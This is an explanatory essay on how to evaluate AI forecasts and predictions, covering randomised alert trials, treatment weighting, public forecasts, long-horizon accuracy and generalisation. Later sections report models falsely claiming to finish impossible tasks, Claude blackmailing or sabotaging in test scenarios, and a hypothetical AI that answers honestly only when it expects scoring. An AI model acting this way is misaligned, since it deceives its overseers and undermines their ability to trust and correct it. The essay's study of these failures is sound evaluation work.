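### Randomising who sees the prediction

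Evaluators can test whether predictions help by running the AI on everyone and showing its output for a random half. Hidden predictions can't influence outcomes, so the other half shows how accurate the AI is under current practice. Comparing outcomes between the two halves measures the effect of showing the predictions.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of this kind with 15,965 hospital patients. The AI used each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. In the group whose doctors received warnings, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. The benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, as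 one would expect if the warnings caused it.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial of another AI, which looks for weakly pumping hearts. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in more patients in the AI group, although they ordered heart ultrasounds about as often (for 17.1% of patients, compared with 17.3% in the control group). But the AI had no detectable effect on deaths over 30 days (4.3% of patients, compared with 4.5% in the control group).

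Alerts can also do harm. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomized 6,030 patients with a sudden loss of kidney function. The alerts reported an existing problem found by a blood test, not a prediction, but they raise the same question of whether to show them. Among patients with alerts, 21.3% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. According to the meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, the trial's researchers considered this a real effect and suggested unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible cause.

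Studies with weaker designs reported more favorable results for the same kind of alert. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* includes ten non-randomized studies, seven of which found that patients did better. Comparing patients before and after a hospital introduces alerts can make the alerts look responsible for improvements that would have happened anyway.

When patients are randomized one by one, a doctor who sees alerts for some of them may start treating the others differently, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing the doctors or other caregivers instead. That requires more patients, because those with the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the formula for grouped claims gives a divisor of about 3, so the trial needs about three times as many patients.

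### Estimating outcomes under a fixed treatment policy

Sometimes nobody can randomize, and the only data come from patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy as if everyone had followed one treatment policy:

1. Choose the policy, such as never receiving a transplant.
2. Stop counting each patient's follow-up when their treatment departs from it.
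3. Weight the remaining patients by one divided by their chance of still following the policy, given their health up to then.
4. Calculate calibration, the AUC and the Brier score with these weights.

For example, suppose doctors treat 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones, and evaluators want to know the risk without treatment.

| Group | Patients | Untreated | Events among the untreated | Weighted events |
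|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 100 | 40 | 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200 |
| Low risk | 500 | 400 | 40 | 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 |

The event rate among the untreated patients is 80 in 500, or 16%. If nobody had received treatment, the overall rate would have been 250 in 1,000, or 25%. A model that correctly predicted 25% on average would look far too pessimistic if the evaluation left out the treated patients.

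The method depends on four assumptions:

- The records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.
- The policy is specific enough that patients who followed it had the outcomes it would produce. "Takes the drug" may be too vague if doses vary widely.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of following the policy. If doctors always treat the sickest patients, the data cannot show what would happen to them untreated.
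- The statistical model used to calculate the weights is correct.

The first assumption is the hardest to defend, because doctors often treat a patient for looking ill without recording that reason. In simulations that deliberately broke the assumptions, the estimates were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons the bias was smaller than the bias from leaving out patients who had not followed the policy.

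Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to data on 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver. The models predicted the chance of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The AUC was 0.78 without a transplant but only 0.55 with one, so the models were fairly good at identifying who most needed a liver but poor at identifying who would do badly after receiving one. A single AUC for everyone on the list would not have shown this difference.

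### When a hidden warning could save someone

Silent tests and randomized trials both withhold some warnings that will turn out to be right. If a hospital ran REDMOD silently for three years, it would have a list of patients whose cancer the model had flagged but whom nobody had told.

One reply is that nobody yet knows whether telling them would help. In the group with new-onset diabetes and a high ENDPAC score, about one flag in nine would be correct, so for each patient who might benefit, eight others would face a needless work-up. Doctors' intuitions about whether a warning would help are not reliable. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), Wilson recalls that kidney specialists often felt they could have prevented dialysis or deaths if colleagues had called them earlier. After the trial, Wilson warned that programmes that seem obviously good may have unintended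 consequences, according to *Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results*.

This reply weakens as evidence accumulates, so trials need stopping rules. An independent board reviews the results at set times and ends the trial if one group is clearly doing better. The board has to require stronger evidence at each review than it would at a single final analysis. If it used the usual 5% test at five evenly spaced reviews, it would wrongly stop a trial of a useless alert about 14% of the time. Stopping rules protect people less when outcomes take years to measure. If a trial counts deaths at 90 days, the board can act while patients are still joining, but if it counts them at three years, most patients will have joined before the board has much data.

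Evaluators can also hide less of the AI's output. A separate team could read the hidden output each day and pass on anything urgent that a doctor can confirm immediately, such as a visible lump. But if the team passed on every very high score, evaluators couldn't test those scores on patients whose care the prediction hadn't influenced. The hospital could then compare patients just above the disclosure threshold with those just below it, but this would measure the effect of a warning only near the threshold. Testing on stored scans from patients whose outcomes have already happened avoids the choice between warning patients and preserving the test, but it can't show what a warning would have changed.

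### Public forecasts

A hospital can hide a prediction from some doctors, but everyone can read a published forecast of a national election. A forecast that one candidate will win easily might attract more voters to that candidate or persuade existing supporters to stay at home. The election happens only once, so evaluators cannot compare its result with what would have happened without the forecast.

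Financial markets have the same problem. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a well-known study of the Black–Scholes–Merton model for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. According to the study, the model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved, so its prices matched the market's well partly because people used it.

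Arun, whose recursive forecasting also assumes that forecasts don't affect events, gives an example about rival AI laboratories. Each asks an AI whether the others will keep to cautious schedules, and it predicts that most will speed up. Each laboratory concludes that caution is pointless and speeds up too. The forecast was accurate, but if the AI had predicted caution, that might have come true as well. Either forecast would get a good Brier score, even though only one leads to a race. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows a general version of this problem, in which a predictor can shape events while no practical test can distinguish its predictions from the true outcomes.

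Sealing a forecast until the event is over lets evaluators test it without the forecast affecting the outcome, but nobody can use it in the meantime. Evaluators could instead ask the AI to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. But once the forecast is public, nobody can observe that outcome, so evaluators cannot score the prediction.

Random disclosure can help when there are many similar events. Suppose an AI forecasts 400 local elections, and evaluators publish a random 200 of the forecasts and seal the rest. They can measure the AI's accuracy on the sealed half, and a difference in results between the halves would show that publication matters. The comparison is imperfect because voters in one district may read the forecast for another, and local elections may not respond to forecasts as a national one does. For a single event such as a race between laboratories, evaluators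 have only the AI's record on sealed forecasts about other events, which can't show how the laboratories would react to a published forecast about their race.

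## What a good record does not establish

Suppose an AI beat its comparator over thousands of claims, and the evaluators sealed its forecasts, waited for the outcomes, and found no leakage or shortcuts. This record is evidence that the AI was good at those claims. Buyers may also want to trust it over longer periods, on questions nobody can check, or after an upgrade, but each of these uses needs further evidence.

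### From months to years

AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as skilled people. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots, AI systems that research and answer questions without human help, compete with ten professional forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. The score for a question is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 79.8% and 80%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, the difference between 65.5% and 80%.

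The summer gap is not statistically significant, but that does not show the teams are equally good. The p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots' favour. Four of the ten professionals also did better than every individual bot.

According to Metaculus, a typical question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. All the questions resolved by May. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rightly argues that such short-term questions limit the conclusions the results can support, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making this argument.

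A good record on short-term questions does not establish accuracy on long-term ones, partly because small errors in estimating risk compound over time. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each month, its chance of happening within *T* months is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of going bankrupt each month, and an AI estimates 0.5%. Over three months, the AI's estimate is 1.5% when the true figure is 3.0%, which worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0002. Over six years, its estimate is 30% when the true figure is 52%, which worsens the score by 0.045. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting this error would take about 4,100 independent three-month claims, but only about 170 six-year ones. A tournament with a few hundred short-term questions would probably not detect it.

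*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how well people forecast over decades. It scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The table compares their Brier scores with those someone would have got by always giving the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

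| Horizon | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Nuclear weapons: true frequency | Borders: forecasters | Borders: true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters still had some skill after 25 years, but how much depended on the subject. Specialists in nuclear weapons beat the other forecasters on that subject (0.05 against 0.08 at 25 years), while specialists in border conflicts had no advantage on borders. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast on borders. A buyer therefore can't assume that skill fades at the same rate in different subjects.

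Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly, which favours a forecaster. Only three countries on their list became declared nuclear powers, so a few events decided much of the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines whether short-term accuracy is a guide to whose long-term views to trust. In 2022 the institute collected forecasts from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments). After 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the correlations between a person's accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others.

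This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless over the long term, because the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in skill by just 0.18 standard deviations, and nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. But the results do give reason to doubt that skill in forecasting one subject carries over to another. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Subject experts were closer, at 8.6%.

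### From claims that resolve to claims that never do

The claims that resolve are not a random sample of the claims an AI makes. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked at historical long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. Others were precise but practically uncheckable, for instance because a government agency had stopped measuring the quantity. The claims that evaluators can score tend to be about things somebody measures regularly, and an AI has more data to learn from on those subjects.

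If an AI makes 1,000 claims, and 480 of the 600 that resolve are right, its record is 80%. If the other 400 never resolve, its accuracy over all 1,000 could be anything from 48% to 88%. The weighting methods described earlier can't narrow this range if a whole class of claims never resolves, because no resolved claim can represent that class.

An AI might also answer differently when a question seems unlikely to be scored. Questions that evaluators will score usually state a deadline and the source that will settle the answer, so a model could learn to recognize them. If its developers rewarded accuracy on those questions and graders' approval on all others, it could learn to give honest probabilities on the scored questions and persuasive answers on the rest.

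False reports are already common on some tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers could tell these reports were false because they knew the tasks were impossible, but on a task that nobody could check, the same report would look like a success.

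Evaluators can partly test whether an AI forecasts less accurately when it expects no check. They could take several thousand questions whose outcomes will become known and present a random half of them as questions nobody will ever check, with no deadline or source. If the forecasts in that half are less accurate, the AI's record overstates how well it answers when it expects no check. If there is no difference, the AI may not have believed that nobody would check.

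### From easy tasks to hard ones

Some developers hope to train AI on tasks that people can check and then use it on tasks that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this approach for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They point out that developers would have to predict how well the training carries over, because they can't directly measure performance on the uncheckable tasks.

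Researchers at OpenAI began one line of work on this in 2023, called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained strong models on answers from much weaker ones, which contained many errors, and calculated:

share of the gap recovered = (score after training on weak answers − weak model's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60%, and the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers and 90% after training on correct ones, the share of the gap recovered is 15 ÷ 30 = 50%. The strong models usually did better than their weak teachers. But calculating the share requires correct answers, so nobody can do it for a question that will never have one.

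Later studies disagree about how much training on easy questions helps with hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study that found training on easy questions almost as good as training on hard ones, and others that found hard questions worked better. One possible reason is that most of these studies relied on human judgements of difficulty.

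Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. They used a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability 1 ÷ [1 + *e*^(*β* − *θ*)]. They sorted each of six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. When the levels were far apart, it sometimes made a model perform worse than it had with no training.

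How hard a question was for people, as indicated by school grade, for example, had little relation to how hard it was for the models. Tasks that seem only slightly harder than those an AI is already used for may therefore be much harder for the AI. The models in the study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest current models may generalize better. All the questions also had known answers, so even a good result would not have shown how well the models answer questions that can't be checked.

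A good score is even less informative when the AI has been trained on cases like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaved well reduced this to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on similar situations did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

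In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values. A test that resembles the shared examples might not tell them apart, even if they differ elsewhere.

There is still a case for cautious extrapolation. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on conversations in which it advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they improved the test score by the same amount as a set of the other kind of training text 28 times as large. They also improved the audit results. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier on school science questions to predict whether a model knows an answer, and found that it worked to some degree on other subjects,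 including mathematics. It would also be a mistake to ignore a forecaster's record altogether. Tetlock and colleagues describe the argument that ignoring it makes sense only for someone certain that the future has nothing in common with the past.

Evaluators can make extrapolation safer by moving in small steps and measuring the AI's performance at each one. They can leave whole categories out of development, such as all trials of heart drugs, and see how much the AI's lead over its comparator shrinks there. They can also measure how the lead changes at longer horizons. A lead of 0.03 at one month, 0.02 at six months and 0.01 at a year gives no reason to expect any lead at six years, whereas a steady 0.03 would be encouraging.

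Beyond the tested range, users can move the AI's forecasts towards the base rate. If the AI forecasts 80% and the base rate is 50%, using 65% raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.12 if the event happens, but lowers it from 0.64 to 0.42 if it doesn't.

### From this model to the next

ARC Prize, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, lists 13 newly tested models between 7 October and 20 November 2026, including three versions of Google's Gemini 4. At that pace, hardly anyone will still be using a model by the time a five-year test of it ends.

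Evaluators can instead test a fixed procedure, using each new model in it. Metaculus does this with its own bots and ran 65 of them in the spring tournament. Each bot generally searches the news, answers a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submits a combination of the five forecasts. The prompt has stayed nearly the same since 2024. This tests whether the best available model, used in this way, beats the comparator, and each new model adds to the evidence.

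The spring results show why each model needs its own test. The bot using GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points above the average of Metaculus's bots, while the one using its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6 points above it. The difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that the upgrade helped. A fixed procedure can also fall behind. Metaculus's best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other people built more elaborate systems.

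When a company replaces a model, running both versions on the saved inputs shows how much of the old record still applies. If *d* is the root-mean-square gap between their forecasts, the square roots of their Brier scores can differ by at most *d*. Suppose the old model scored 0.160, the square of 0.40, and *d* is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The new model's score on the same claims must then lie between about 0.12 (0.35²) and 0.20 (0.45²), so a lead of 0.01 held by the old model might not carry over to the new one. To guarantee that the lead carried over, *d* would have to be no more than about 1 point.

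### From no failures to safety

A hospital that uses an AI 1,000 times without a serious failure may conclude that it is safe. If each use has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free uses. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and the hospital needs about 47,000 uses. Even 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a widely used system, since one that handles a million cases a day would fail 100 times a day.

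When a small number of successive models, *n*, have all beaten their comparator, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of such models that would fail to beat it is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For six models, the bound is 39%.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that evaluators notice every failure, and that the trials resemble real use. If 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the AI always treats the versions of a situation alike, they count as 300 trials and the bound is 1%. If evaluators notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

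How closely a test resembles real use is harder to measure. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The most dangerous failures can't be tested realistically because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely put an AI in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does.

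Developers therefore combine several indirect tests, which works well only if the tests have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three would miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all fail on the same models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared errors could make a safety assessment badly wrong even when every individual result is correct. They also warn that AI systems with the same training may produce research with more shared errors than human researchers do.

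A period without disasters also gives better scores to forecasters who thought disaster unlikely, whether or not they judged the risk correctly. In 1997, the specialists in nuclear weapons gave nuclear war an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave it 18%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists have the better Brier scores. But 25 years without one is compatible with a risk of up to 11% a year, by the exact formula. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have had the worse average score, 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same chance for the next 100 years, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record would hardly have changed the estimate.

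Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for rare disasters. A forecaster who gave an event probability *p* receives a penalty of −ln(*p*) if it happens. The penalty is 4.6 for a forecaster who said 1% and 2.3 for one who said 10%, whereas their Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, are fairly close. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk, but evaluators still learn little until a disaster happens.

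### From accuracy to reasons, causes and benefit

Accurate forecasts don't require much understanding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. An AI could do well on such questions by following the same rules. Evaluators need the shortcut tests described earlier to find out what its forecasts depend on.

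An AI can also be right about what will happen without knowing how to change it. Suppose it correctly predicts that small companies' drug trials will fail more often than large companies' trials. Small companies may run trials badly, in which case selling a drug to a larger company would help. Or they may be left with the drugs that larger companies have rejected, in which case selling would change nothing. The forecasts would be equally accurate in both cases. Researchers could only separate the two explanations with an experiment, or with an event that moved drugs between companies for reasons unrelated to the drugs' quality.

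The benefit of a prediction depends on what people do with it. Suppose a patient would learn of a pancreatic cancer in 2028 and die in 2029. If an AI flags the cancer in 2026 and treatment makes no difference, the patient still dies in 2029 but has lived three years after diagnosis instead of one. Comparing survival after diagnosis would make the AI look lifesaving, an error doctors call lead-time bias. To avoid it, a trial has to count deaths among everyone it randomized, including people who were never flagged.

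Such a trial can need far more people than a test of accuracy. The accuracy test described earlier would need about 16,000 people over 50 with new-onset diabetes. Suppose 0.5% of this group would die of the cancer during the trial period, and acting on the AI's flags would cut this to 0.4%. A trial would need about 140,000 people, 70,000 in each half, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could recruit fewer people by including only those at higher risk, but the result would then apply only to that higher-risk group.

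An AI that accurately predicts which research will succeed may still do little to help a funder choose projects. It might correctly predict that projects from famous laboratories will be influential, but those laboratories would probably have found the money elsewhere, so funding them would achieve little. To measure the benefit of using the AI, the funder could have the AI and its usual panel each list promising projects, then fund a random half of each list. Ten years later, it could compare the funded and unfunded projects on each list to see where funding had made more difference.
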